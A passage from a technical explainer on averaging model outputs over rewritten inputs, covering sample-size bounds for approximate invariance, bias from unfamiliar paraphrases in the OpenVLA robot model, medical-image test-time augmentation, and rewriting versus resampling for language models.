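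*Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) proves that the same is true of much smoother models. If the model is a linear function of d inputs, averaging over the d rotations of their order is enough to make it invariant to all d! orderings. But if the model can be any polynomial of degree up to d(d + 1)/2 − 1, exact invariance requires averaging over all d! orderings. With four inputs, that means averaging over 24 orderings for polynomials of degree up to 9.

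Approximate invariance needs far fewer rewrites. The *relative error* measures how close the model gets to invariance. It is the root mean square difference between the sample's average and the orbit average, divided by the root mean square difference between the model's own outputs and the orbit average, with both taken over all starting versions. It is 0 if the sample makes the model exactly invariant, and 1 if averaging gets no closer to the orbit average than single queries do.

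Tahmasebi and Weber's 2026 paper gives a bound for n rewrites drawn independently and uniformly from the group. With probability at least 1 − δ,

relative error ≤ (8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ)/n)

for every model at once. For a fixed relative error, the number of rewrites therefore grows only with the logarithm of the size of the group.

One sample can serve every model because the error bound depends only on which rewrites are in the sample. Applying a rewrite before querying the model reorders the list of its outputs on all |G| versions of an input, so each rewrite corresponds to a |G| × |G| reordering matrix. Averaging over a sample of n rewrites corresponds to the mean of their matrices, and averaging over the whole group corresponds to a matrix with 1/|G| in every position. The relative error of any model is at most the largest factor by which the difference between these two matrices can stretch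 a list.

The matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard result about sums of random matrices, limits how large the factor is likely to be. The probability that it reaches t, for t below 1, is at most

2|G| exp(−3nt²/8).

To keep this below δ as the group grows, n has to grow with ln|G|. If the model returns a score for each answer option, the same matrix acts on every option's list, so the number of options makes no difference. The bound also covers models with random decoding, because once the model has produced a set of responses, they form a list like any other.

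Some groups need a logarithmic number of rewrites. In the puzzles about people's heights, for example, a rewrite can replace "taller than" with "shorter than" in any of the comparisons. Suppose a puzzle has three comparisons and the sample consists of two rewrites, one that flips the first and second comparisons and one that flips the second and third. If a model returns 1 when an even number of comparisons use "shorter" and −1 otherwise, neither rewrite changes its output, because each flips two comparisons. The sample's average is therefore always 1 or −1, although the orbit average is 0.

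With k comparisons there are 2ᵏ versions, so k = log₂|G|. For any sample of fewer than k rewrites, some model of this kind has a relative error of 1, so no better bound can hold for all groups.

For other groups, this argument gives a weaker lower limit. Tahmasebi and Weber's 2025 paper shows that a sample must contain enough transformations to generate the whole group by repeated combination. Two transformations, swapping the first two items and rotating the list by one place, are enough to generate all orderings of a list. The 2026 paper also calculates the exact worst-case relative error for small groups. For flips, larger groups needed proportionally more rewrites, as the theory requires. For orderings of three to seven items, the results were nearly the same at every size.

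### From the bound to a number of queries

Solving the bound for n gives

n ≥ (64/9) ln(|G|/δ)/ε²,

where ε is the relative error that the user will accept. Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The table compares the 2026 bound with a tighter one from the 2025 paper and with the number suggested by the 1/√n rule for a single model.

| Rewrites | Size of group | 2026 bound | 2025 bound | 1/√n rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
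| Labellings of 20 nodes | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1,290 | about 490 | 4 |
| Orderings of four options | 24 | about 176 | about 74 | 4 |

For the graph, even 1,290 is tiny compared with the number of labellings. For the four options, both bounds are useless, since a user can query all 24 orderings and get exact invariance. The calculations in the two papers are nearly the same, but the later one rounds more loosely. The papers also define ε differently. In the 2025 paper it is the squared relative error, so ε = 0.25 there means a relative error of 0.5.

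The last column is much smaller because it concerns one model chosen without looking at the sample. For such a model, the expected squared relative error is exactly 1/n, by the calculation for a single input. The bound has to hold even for a model designed to defeat the sample, like the one that counts "shorter" comparisons. For the 20-node graph, this stronger requirement multiplies the number of rewrites by more than 300.

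Real language models behaved like the typical case. Tahmasebi and Weber measured the relative error of Qwen2.5-7B on seven kinds of question about graphs with 8 to 32 nodes, using one shared set of rewrites and four ways of turning its next-token probabilities into scores. They estimated each orbit average from 64 other rewrites and corrected for the noise in that estimate. The relative error times √n stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 for every graph size and scoring method, excluding questions on which the scores barely varied. Over the same range of graph sizes, ln|G| grew from about 25 to more than 300. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gave almost the same curves.

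They also trained a small network to count edges in graphs written in one standard format. On randomly rewritten graphs it was right 85% of the time. Averaging its probabilities over 16 rewrites raised this to 99.5%, and 64 rewrites brought it to 100%. Its relative error with one, two, four and eight rewrites was 1.00, 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, which matches 1/√n to two decimal places.

An experiment in the 2025 paper used a network with 20 numerical inputs and a target that ignored their signs. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to flip the signs, but most of the improvement in test error came from the first 32. Tahmasebi and Weber see this as strong agreement with their logarithmic bound. But the simpler calculation predicts the same result for a group of any size, because 32 random rewrites remove on average 97% of the squared error that averaging can remove. So the experiment doesn't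 test whether the number of rewrites has to grow with the logarithm of the group's size.

The 1/√n rule is the better guide for a user with one model and one question. The logarithmic bound matters to someone who wants to choose one set of rewrites and reuse it for any model.

### From scores to answers

A small error in the scores matters only if it changes which option comes first. Tahmasebi and Weber's 2026 paper translates the bound on scores into a bound on wrong answers. Let R_G be the error rate of the full orbit average and R_S that of the sample's average, measured over random inputs and starting versions. Let Δ be the *margin*, the gap between the two highest scores in the orbit average. For any threshold t above zero,

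R_S ≤ R_G + P(Δ ≤ t) + (128/(9t²)) × (ln(|G|/δ)/n) × V.

V is the variance of the scores over the orbit, added up over the options and averaged over inputs.

The first term covers inputs that the full orbit average gets wrong, and the second covers inputs on which its decision is close. The third limits how often sampling error can overturn a clear decision. If the top option leads by more than t, the scores must move by a total squared distance of at least t²/2 before another option can overtake it. The mean squared sampling error limits how many starting versions can have an error that large. Raising t shrinks the third term but counts more inputs as close.

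The bound is more useful for separating the causes of error than for predicting their size. For the 24 orderings of four options, with V = 0.06, t = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the third term is about 132/n, so getting it below 5% would take more than 2,600 random draws. Using the 1/n rate instead of the worst-case bound, it would take 60. Querying each of the 24 orderings once removes this source of error.

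Closer decisions need more rewrites. If a yes-or-no question gets the answer "yes" on 80% of its versions, seven random rewrites are enough for a majority vote to come out "yes" with at least 95% probability. It takes about 65 rewrites if the share is 60%, and about 1,700 if it is 52%. The extra queries only make the vote more likely to match the majority answer across all versions, whether or not that answer is right.

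More queries can't reduce R_G. On graphs with 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges at a particular node correctly 44% of the time with a single greedy answer and 39% with a vote over sixteen rewrites. Its answer changed between versions on 90% of the graphs, but as with the cycle question, most versions of a typical graph led to a wrong answer. It counted triangles in these graphs correctly 6% of the time with one answer and 7% with the vote.

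The bound on relative error is also an average over starting versions, so it doesn't guarantee a stable answer for each of them. Suppose a sample achieves a relative error of 0.1 on the labellings of a 20-node graph. For up to 1% of the starting labellings, or about 24 quadrillion, the sample's average could still be as far from the orbit average as a typical single output is. These may be rare enough to ignore if labellings arise at random, but not if an attacker can choose which one the user submits.

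## Rewrites that the model handles worse than the original

Adding more rewrites brings an ensemble's output closer to the model's average output over all possible rewrites. But that average can be much worse than the model's answer to the original input, especially if the training data contained only one form of each input.

### Bias and noise

Let y be the correct output and fₖ the model's output on version k of the input. Then

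fₖ = y + bₖ + eₖ,

where bₖ is the *bias* on that version, meaning the model's average error there, and eₖ is the *noise* from random decoding, which averages to zero. The error of the mean of K outputs is the average bias plus the average noise. If the queries are independent, the cross terms in the square of that error average to zero, much as the middle term did in the calculation for one orbit. This leaves

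expected squared error = ((1/K) Σ bₖ)² + (1/K²) Σ σₖ²,

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise on version k. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, use this formula to explain why combining paraphrases failed for a robot.

A single query on the original, version 1, has an expected squared error of b₁² + σ₁². Querying it K times reduces the noise term to σ₁²/K but leaves the bias term unchanged. Querying K different versions also reduces the noise, but it replaces b₁ with the average bias across those versions, which may be larger.

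For example, suppose a model has no bias on the original, the same bias b on each of K − 1 rewrites, and noise of variance σ² on every version. The mean of all K outputs has an expected squared error of

((K − 1)b/K)² + σ²/K,

compared with σ² for the original alone. Averaging therefore helps only if b² is less than σ²K/(K − 1). With four versions, the bias has to be smaller than about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the model decodes without randomness, σ is zero and any bias that the rewrites share makes the average worse. Biases in opposite directions can still cancel.

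Averaging is guaranteed to lower the squared error on original inputs if every version of an input is equally common, but this condition fails when developers train and test a model on one standard form.

### A robot model trained on ten instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks in four suites of ten. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, has a separate fine-tuned version for each suite. Each version was fine-tuned on one fixed wording per task, and the benchmark uses the same wordings. People instructing a real robot would rarely use those exact words.

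Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, where every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. The instruction identifies the bowl by its position, such as on the stove or next to a small dish. At every step they ran OpenVLA on the training instruction and on three paraphrases written by a language model. The robot made the medoid of the predicted movements, which is the one closest to the others. They compared this with other methods in 250 trials each, using the same starting positions.

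| Method | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Training instruction | 85.6 |
| One paraphrase for the whole trial | 47.6 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| Most confident of three paraphrases | 57.6 |
| Medoid of four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0 |
| One of the four instructions, drawn once per trial | 58.4 |
| One of the four instructions, drawn at every step | 66.4 |
| Medoid of the four instructions | 68.8 |
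| One sample from the training instruction | 82.0 |
| Medoid of four samples from the training instruction | 86.4 |

Using one paraphrase lowered performance by 38 points. The medoid of three paraphrases recovered 5.6 of those points, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to 12.0. This comparison is the most realistic because a user's own wording is unlikely to match the training instruction.

Adding the training instruction raised success to 68.8%, still 16.8 points below using that instruction alone. The medoid movement came from the training instruction on 28% of steps, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. Drawing one of the four instructions at random at every step reached 66.4%, only 2.4 points lower, and two runs of the same baseline differed by 2.0 points. Comparing the four movements therefore probably added little. Most of the improvement over a single paraphrase seems to have come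 from using the training instruction some of the time and from not following a bad paraphrase for a whole trial.

The model's confidence was not a good guide to the best instruction either. When the robot made whichever of the four movements the model was most confident in, that movement came from the training instruction on 37% of steps, and the success rate over 100 trials was 13 points lower than with the training instruction alone.

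To check whether the medoid rule caused the harm, Li and colleagues applied it to four random samples from the training instruction. Success was 86.4%, about the same as without sampling, so the harm came from the paraphrases.

Four samples from one paraphrase reached 58.0%, 10.4 points above the same paraphrase decoded without sampling. Li and colleagues take this gain as evidence that the medoid reduces noise, but a single random sample is the fairer baseline, because decoding without sampling has no random noise to reduce. Four samples beat that baseline by 6.4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 11.6, or from −1.6 to 14.0 if it also allows for differences between tasks. Success was still 27.6 points lower than with the training instruction, as one would expect if the paraphrase introduces a bias that repeated sampling can't remove. The results match the formula only qualitatively, because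 the formula describes the squared error of one mean, while the experiment counts tasks completed after many medoid choices.

Training had strongly favoured one wording of the instruction. On a batch of the fine-tuning demonstrations, the model's log loss was 0.0002 with the training instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase, corresponding to probabilities of 99.98% and about 7% for each part of the demonstrated movement.

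### Changed tasks and unfamiliar wording

One of the researchers compared all 240 paraphrases used in the trials with the original instructions and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task, although a language model had accepted every one as equivalent. The researcher did not see which suite each paraphrase came from or what kind it was.

However, drift explains little of the drop in success. When Li and colleagues counted only the trials with paraphrases that the annotator had accepted, the drop on LIBERO-Spatial shrank from 38.0 to 35.7 points. The 32% figure is uncertain because it comes from one annotator who knew the hypotheses, but a drop this large among the accepted paraphrases must have another cause.

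The wording itself mattered more. Replacing words with synonyms lowered OpenVLA's score by 14.8 points, typos and changes of capitalisation by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0. Across 210 paraphrases, the drop tended to be smaller when the text was closer to the training instruction, but the annotator's verdict did not predict the drop at all.

The verdict on whether a paraphrase changed the task did matter on LIBERO-Goal, a suite in which ten different tasks share one scene. Paraphrases that changed the task lowered performance by 55.8 points there, and the others lowered it by 31.8. Some of the extra drop comes from correct behaviour, because a robot that follows a changed instruction will fail at the original task.

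### Stronger robot models

Li and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that uses a second camera on the robot's wrist and plans eight movements at a time, and π0.5, a model from a different family. On LIBERO-Spatial, paraphrasing the instruction lowered these models' scores by only about one point. The drop could be small because a model interprets many wordings correctly, or because the instruction doesn't affect its actions.

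To tell these apart, the researchers gave each model the instruction for a different task and counted how often it still completed the original one. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.0% of trials with the right instruction and 96.4% with a wrong one. At most 2% of its success depended on the instruction, because it could pick the right object from the scene alone.

For each model, the table shows the share of success that depended on the instruction and the change in success, in points, from using one paraphrase.

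| Suite | OpenVLA share (%) | Change | OpenVLA-OFT share (%) | Change | π0.5 share (%) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 97 | −38.0 | 23 | −1.0 | 27 | −1.2 |
| Object | 99 | −15.6 | 2 | −1.6 | 67 | +1.0 |
| Goal | 100 | −36.8 | 100 | −10.4 | 100 | −7.2 |
| Long | 100 | −19.0 | 8 | −3.0 | 39 | −4.0 |

Rewording the instruction clearly hurt the two stronger models only on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Even there, it hurt them far less than OpenVLA, so they do follow most rewordings. On LIBERO-Object, by contrast, OpenVLA-OFT is nearly invariant to paraphrase mainly because the instruction hardly affects what it does. That gives high accuracy on this benchmark, but it would be a serious fault in a robot that must fetch whichever object a user names.

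Ensembling did not help OpenVLA-OFT much either. On LIBERO-Spatial, no method differed from the training instruction by more than 1.6 points. Adding an extra mug to the scene lowered success to 88.6%, and the medoid of four instructions reached 90.0%, a difference that could be chance. On LIBERO-Goal, the training instruction succeeded every time, while the medoid of four instructions succeeded 96.0% of the time, the medoid of three paraphrases 93.2%, and one paraphrase 89.6%.

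### Training on the paraphrases

If the model handles paraphrases badly because its training never included them, adding them to the training data should remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its original demonstrations, replacing each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases of the ten tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others fixed. To test whether more training alone would help, they gave a control model the same extra training with the original instructions.

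| Model | Training instruction (%) | Paraphrase (%) | New paraphrase (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |

The last column uses paraphrases in a more conversational style that neither model had seen in training. The control lost about as much as the untouched model when the wording changed, so the benefit came from the variety of wordings. A second training run gave similar results. Both kinds of extra training slightly lowered success with the training instruction, but on this suite the drops could be due to chance.

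The model trained on paraphrases still depended on its instructions. When given an instruction for a different task, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of trials. On LIBERO-Goal, the same method reduced the drop in success caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 to 4.0 points for OpenVLA, and from 10.4 points to zero for OpenVLA-OFT. The extra training also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with the training instruction by about three points, and this decline also occurred in the control.

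Training on paraphrases may have made the model too tolerant of changes in wording. On LIBERO-Spatial, the paraphrases that the annotator thought changed the task lowered the control's score by 40.2 points but the paraphrase-trained model's by only 1.9. Labels from one annotator aren't enough to tell whether the paraphrase-trained model ignores some real changes to the task or the annotator was too strict about how the instructions describe a position.

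After the training, the medoid of four instructions scored 3.2 points higher than the training instruction alone, with an interval from −2.4 to 8.8. Ensembling no longer hurt, but it had no clear benefit. Querying four instructions also took OpenVLA-OFT three times as long per step as querying one, whereas the extra training takes about an hour and happens once.

All of these tests were in simulation, and ten fixed instructions are an extreme case. A robot model trained on varied language would probably depend much less on any one wording. Other training remedies exist, but they have their own drawbacks.

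### Medical images

Averaging can fail in the same way on images. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four kinds of classifier on three sets of small medical images showing colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. At test time, each classifier averaged its probabilities over 50 altered copies of the image, excluding the original. The alterations combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast. The table shows accuracy on the original image, then accuracy when averaging over the 50 copies.

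| Classifier | Colon tissue (%) | Skin lesions (%) | Blood cells (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 51.3 → 46.0 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 74.7 → 67.1 |
| Two-layer network | 50.4 → 49.9 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 79.5 → 70.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 73.2 | 94.5 → 79.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0 → 55.4 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 95.7 → 85.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 31.6 points. Three of the drops were smaller than one point, and the smallest, 0.1 points, is about two of the 2,005 skin images in the test set. Majority votes and confidence weighting gave similar results to averaging, so the combination rule did not cause the drops.

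Medeiros writes that accuracy falls as the number of copies grows, and also that it drops sharply with one copy and then partly recovers. The reported numbers support the second description. ResNet-18 lost up to 43 points on colon tissue with one copy and 31.6 with 50. On blood cells it lost 21.1 points with one copy, 9.2 with ten and 10.0 with 50. The formula predicts this pattern for biased rewrites, because the first few copies remove most of the noise and further copies leave the bias in place.

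The paper attributes these losses mainly to batch normalisation. Networks that use it rescale their internal signals with averages and variances recorded during training, and these may not suit altered images. Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, because logistic regression and the two-layer network don't use it and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, not much less than ResNet-18's 10.0.

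A follow-up experiment suggests that the model's stored averages and variances contribute to the accuracy loss. Medeiros recalculated them from the altered images and included the original image when averaging predictions. With ten copies, ResNet-18's accuracy loss on blood cells shrank to 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 when only the original was added. On colon tissue, however, recalculating the stored values made accuracy worse.

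A broader explanation is that the classifiers had trained only on unaltered images, so every altered copy was unfamiliar. This would apply to all four classifiers, but Medeiros did not test it by training them on altered images, as Li and colleagues did with altered instructions.

The small size of the images, 28 by 28 pixels, probably made things worse. Medeiros argues that the same alterations would change larger images less. Rotating or enlarging an image also blurs it, and a blur one pixel wide can hide much of the texture in a 28-pixel picture of tissue. The rotation itself, though, moves every part of the picture by the same proportion at any size. On blood cells, changes of brightness, contrast and blur did less harm than flips, rotations and crops. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the original images to 90.1% with the first group of alterations, 88.1% with the second and 85.4%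 with both.

These results don't show that averaging generally fails in medicine. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) notes that averaging over altered copies is routine in work on tissue images, but that most earlier studies examined only whether it helped a particular model on a particular task.

Averaging also changed how well the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy. Medeiros measured this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions, the one case where accuracy rose, the calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.039. For the small convolutional network on blood cells, it rose from 0.011 to 0.136.

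Averaging a model's predictions over several versions of an input can't produce a top probability higher than the average of the individual top probabilities, and it lowers confidence when the versions lead to different top answers. This helps an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

### How much of the loss averaging recovers

The next table compares the loss from one rewrite with the loss from an ensemble that leaves out the original. Both losses are in points below the score on the original input.

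| Model and task | One rewrite | Ensemble | Rewrites in the ensemble | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 38.0 | 32.4 | 3 | 15% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 10.4 | 6.8 | 3 | 35% |
| ResNet-18, colon tissue | 43 | 31.6 | 50 | 27% |
| Small convolutional network, colon tissue | 37.0 | 28.6 | 50 | 23% |
| ResNet-18, blood cells | 21.1 | 10.0 | 50 | 53% |

In all five cases, using the original input alone was better than the ensemble. The ensemble was better than a single rewrite in every case, though for the two robot models the gain could be chance. Comparing the ensemble only with single rewrites would therefore wrongly suggest that it worked.

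### Keeping the original in the ensemble

A common precaution is to include the original input among the versions. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), for example, describes a method for images that always does so. If the original has weight w and the rewrites share the rest, the bias of the average is

wb₁ + (1 − w) × (average bias of the rewrites).

With equal weights and N rewrites, the original's weight w in the average is 1/(N + 1), which is 50% for one rewrite, 9% for ten and 2% for 50.

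The results on medical images show this dilution. Adding the original image to a single altered copy reduced the small convolutional network's loss on colon tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points, and ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 to 2.6. Medeiros found that the benefit shrank with ten or more altered copies.

Giving the original a fixed weight keeps the rewrites from diluting its prediction, but it makes the result depend on which version the user submits. It also doesn't suit voting, because an original with more than half the weight always wins.

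Li and colleagues tried a different rule, in which the robot followed the training instruction unless the resulting movement was an outlier among the four, in which case it made the medoid movement. Success was 83.2%, compared with 85.6% for the training instruction alone, so the rule avoided most of the harm but brought no improvement. It also requires the training instruction, which users who give orders in their own words usually don't know.

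### When averaging still helps

Averaging over rewrites is most likely to beat using the original input alone when the model handles each rewrite nearly as well as the original and makes different errors on different rewrites. Training on similar rewrites helps the model handle them well. Shanmugam and colleagues tested ImageNet networks that had trained on flipped and randomly cropped images. Averaging over flips, crops and slight zooms raised the networks' accuracy by 1.7 points on average. Averaging over the expanded set, mostly alterations the networks had not trained on, raised it by only 0.7 points.

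Unfamiliar rewrites can therefore still help, and this holds for text too. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) used a toxic-comment classifier trained only on unaltered text. They altered comments by inserting, deleting or replacing a random word. Averaging the classifier's predictions for the original and one altered copy usually lowered accuracy slightly. Averaging over the original and four copies, all made with the same kind of alteration, raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points for each of the nine kinds.

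The difference came from how the errors were distributed. The copies tended to agree when alterations corrected a wrong answer, with an average overlap of 0.51. The overlap was only 0.23 when alterations spoiled a right answer, so the other copies often outweighed the error, and the harmful biases in the formula mostly cancelled. Lu and colleagues probably overstate the statistical significance of the gains because they computed it from ten overlapping samples of the same test set.

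Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derive a condition for a two-way classifier that averages its answers, coded as −1 and 1, on an image and one altered copy. Let c be the share of images on which the copy corrects a wrong answer, and r the share on which it spoils a right one. Their formula is equivalent to

change in loss = (r − 3c)/4,

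where the loss is a quarter of the squared error. By this measure averaging helps even if the copy spoils almost three right answers for each one it corrects.

The result is much less favourable for accuracy. When the two answers disagree, their average is zero, which counts as only a quarter of an error. But a user who needs an answer has to break the tie, and a coin toss is wrong half the time. Breaking ties this way changes the error rate by (r − c)/2, so averaging with one copy improves accuracy only if the copy is more accurate than the original. With more copies, or with probabilities instead of bare answers, averaging can help even when the rewrites are less accurate than the original, as it did for the toxic comments.

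Bai and colleagues make their altered copies with an image generator. It distorts the original image, adds random noise, and then removes the noise with the original as a guide, so the object stays recognisable but its pose and details change. They mainly tested this on classifiers that receive one labelled image from each of five unfamiliar classes and assign a new image to the closest class. The classifiers compare embeddings, each averaged over an original and its altered copies, with the original given a weight of 0.5.

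The table shows accuracy on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs, with and without three generated copies of each image.

| | New image alone (%) | New image with copies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images alone | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Labelled images with copies | 61.8 | 64.9 |

The first row is ordinary test-time ensembling, and its gain of 0.3 points is within the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement depends on also adding altered copies of the labelled images, which changes the classifier. The classifier then learns from the altered versions, as a robot model does when it is trained on paraphrases.

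The quality of the copies also mattered. A stronger classifier was 63.3% accurate without copies. Adding one generated copy of each labelled and new image raised accuracy to 67.1%, while using ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes instead lowered it to 57.9%. When the generator did not use the original as a guide, accuracy fell to 53.9%.

Another experiment changed only the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. Its accuracy was 78.8% on the original images, 79.6% after a vote that included two generated copies of each image, and 81.1% with four copies. These copies were made with a much lower noise setting, which generally keeps them closer to the original. The paper gives no margin of error for these gains.

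Another approach is to discard bad rewrites before averaging. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) studied this with CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with written class names. The usual method makes 64 random crops of an image, some of which miss the object, and keeps those with the most confident predictions. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, choosing which crops to keep accounted for 18.9 points of accuracy, and the way of combining them for 2.1.

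On some images the average was wrong but at least one crop led to the right class, so a better choice of crop could have corrected the error. On these images, confidence ranked correct crops above incorrect ones about half the time, no better than chance. Choosing crops partly by how much of the image they contained raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14 of them. Part of this gain may come from tuning the number of crops, which Sukumar and Thayasiyam did only for their own method. They tested two explanations for the advantage of larger crops and rejected both.

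## Rewriting the question compared with asking it again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a user can get several different answers by asking the same question repeatedly. Researchers call this *resampling*, or *self-consistency* when the user takes a majority vote over the answers. Resampling uses as many calls as an ensemble over rewrites but doesn't require producing rewrites, so a fair test of rewriting gives both methods the same number of calls.

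Comparing an ensemble with a single call overstates the benefit of rewriting. When Tahmasebi and Weber asked Qwen2.5-7B to count the edges of graphs with 24 nodes, one greedy answer was right on 42% of the graphs, and a vote over sixteen rewrites was right on 92%. But a vote over sixteen answers to a single version was right on 81%, so repetition alone accounts for 39 of the 50 percentage points gained.

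### What resampling cannot reveal

Suppose a yes-or-no question has four versions, and two models both answer "yes" half the time on the original. On the other three versions, the first model always answers "yes" and the second always answers "no". The orbit average gives "yes" a probability of 0.875 for the first model and 0.125 for the second, so their final answers are opposite.

A user who submits only the original version can't tell the two models apart, because both models' answers are like tosses of the same coin. Any rule for guessing the orbit average's choice from those answers must therefore guess the same way for both models. If the user is equally likely to have either model, the guess is wrong at least half the time, regardless of the number of calls.

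Tahmasebi and Weber prove this for any group with at least two transformations and any question with at least two possible answers. Their proof uses a similar pair of models, which score every option zero on the original version and give the highest score to different options on every other version. The proof also covers procedures that decide after each answer whether to ask again.

The theorem assumes only that a model's behaviour on one input doesn't determine its behaviour on another. It is about which answer the orbit average would choose, and that answer may be wrong. If the right answer in the example is "yes", the second model's orbit average is wrong, while a user who keeps asking the original version gets the right answer half the time. The two models are also an extreme case, since a real model's answers to one version usually predict its answers to the others well. So only experiments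 can show whether rewriting is more accurate than resampling.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

A user can also combine the two methods by drawing m random rewrites and asking each one several times. If the total number of calls is B, the share of answers that choose a given option has variance

U/m + W/B.

U is the variance, across versions, of the probability that the model chooses the option. W is the variance of a single answer to one version, averaged over the versions. Resampling is the case m = 1, where more calls shrink the second term but leave all of U, because the result still depends on which version the user happened to submit.

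With B fixed, the second term is the same however the user divides the calls, so the result varies least when the user asks each of B rewrites once. Four rewrites already remove three quarters of U.

The edge-counting results follow this pattern. With sixteen calls on the 24-node graphs, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when all the calls used one version, 91% with four rewrites, and 93% with eight or sixteen. (These figures come from a separate analysis and differ by about a point from those above.) A user who has to pay for each rewrite could therefore use four and send each one to the model several times.

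### Equal budgets on graphs and puzzles

Tahmasebi and Weber compared the two methods on seven kinds of question about random graphs, with sixteen calls each. A program rewrote the questions, so rewriting needed no extra calls. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answers were also nearly the same length under both methods. The table shows some of the results, with the flip rate measured on the greedy answer.

| Model and task | One greedy answer (%) | 16 answers to one version (%) | 16 rewrites (%) | Gain from rewriting (points) | Flip rate (%) |
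| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all edges, 24 nodes | 42 | 81 | 92 | +10.8 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all edges, 16 nodes | 28 | 60 | 70 | +10.0 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini, all edges, 16 nodes | 71 | 89 | 99 | +9.7 | 79 |
| Phi-4-mini, edges at one node, 16 nodes | 68 | 75 | 82 | +6.9 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all edges, 16 nodes | 63 | 71 | 69 | −1.9 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, edges at one node, 16 nodes | 83 | 85 | 94 | +9.0 | 73 |

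All five gains are statistically significant, but the loss is not. The first gain is large but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 18.4 points. In another run of the same test, using sixteen rewrites gave the right answer on 100% of the graphs, compared with 83% for sixteen answers to one version, a gain of 16.5 points. Accuracy with one version had levelled off by 64 answers in that run, at 89%.

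Across all 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, rewriting was significantly better than resampling in 24 and significantly worse in 3. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in each direction, so it could explain the losses but not the gains. However, all three losses came from asking whether an eight-node graph contains a cycle, where the models' shared bias toward "yes" is a better explanation than chance.

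Rewriting the question can help only if the model's answer depends on which version it gets and the model can do the task. Tahmasebi and Weber therefore sorted the combinations by whether the flip rate was above 50% and whether the greedy answer was right more than 40% of the time.

| Combinations | Number | Significant gains | Significant losses | Mean gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
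| High flip rate, model competent | 60 | 20 | 1 | +2.1 |
| High flip rate, model not competent | 19 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Low flip rate | 19 | 3 | 2 | −0.1 |

Most of the gains fall in the first row, but 39 of its 60 combinations show no significant difference. A competent model whose answers flip often may still not benefit from voting. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges at one node of a 24-node graph, neither kind of vote beat the greedy answer, because most versions of the question led to a wrong count.

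Rewriting helped most on the puzzles about people's heights. With eleven people, Qwen2.5-7B named the tallest correctly 51% of the time with one greedy answer, 79% with sixteen answers to one version, and 99% with sixteen rewrites that reordered the statements and swapped "taller" with "shorter". When the rewrites only reordered the statements, asking one version repeatedly already reached 94%, and rewriting added 5.8 points. Across 27 combinations of question, puzzle size and kind of rewrite, rewriting did significantly better than asking again in 13 and significantly worse in none.

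On the graphs and puzzles, the single version that the model answered repeatedly was also chosen at random. No version had an advantage, so these were the best possible conditions for rewriting. The OpenVLA robot, by contrast, had trained on one exact instruction, and it succeeded far more often with four samples from that instruction than with four different wordings.

Rewriting the question makes little difference when the model's answer rarely depends on the version. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with several labelled examples shown before each review. Reordering the examples changed its answer on only 6% to 8% of the reviews, and voting over the orders changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

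The reported gain of 2.6 points on the science questions from ARC-Challenge comes from comparing sixteen orderings of the options with only three answers to the original order. A fairer comparison, with nearly equal numbers of answers, is between four orderings, which scored 93.4%, and the three answers, which scored 92.2%. That difference is 1.2 points.

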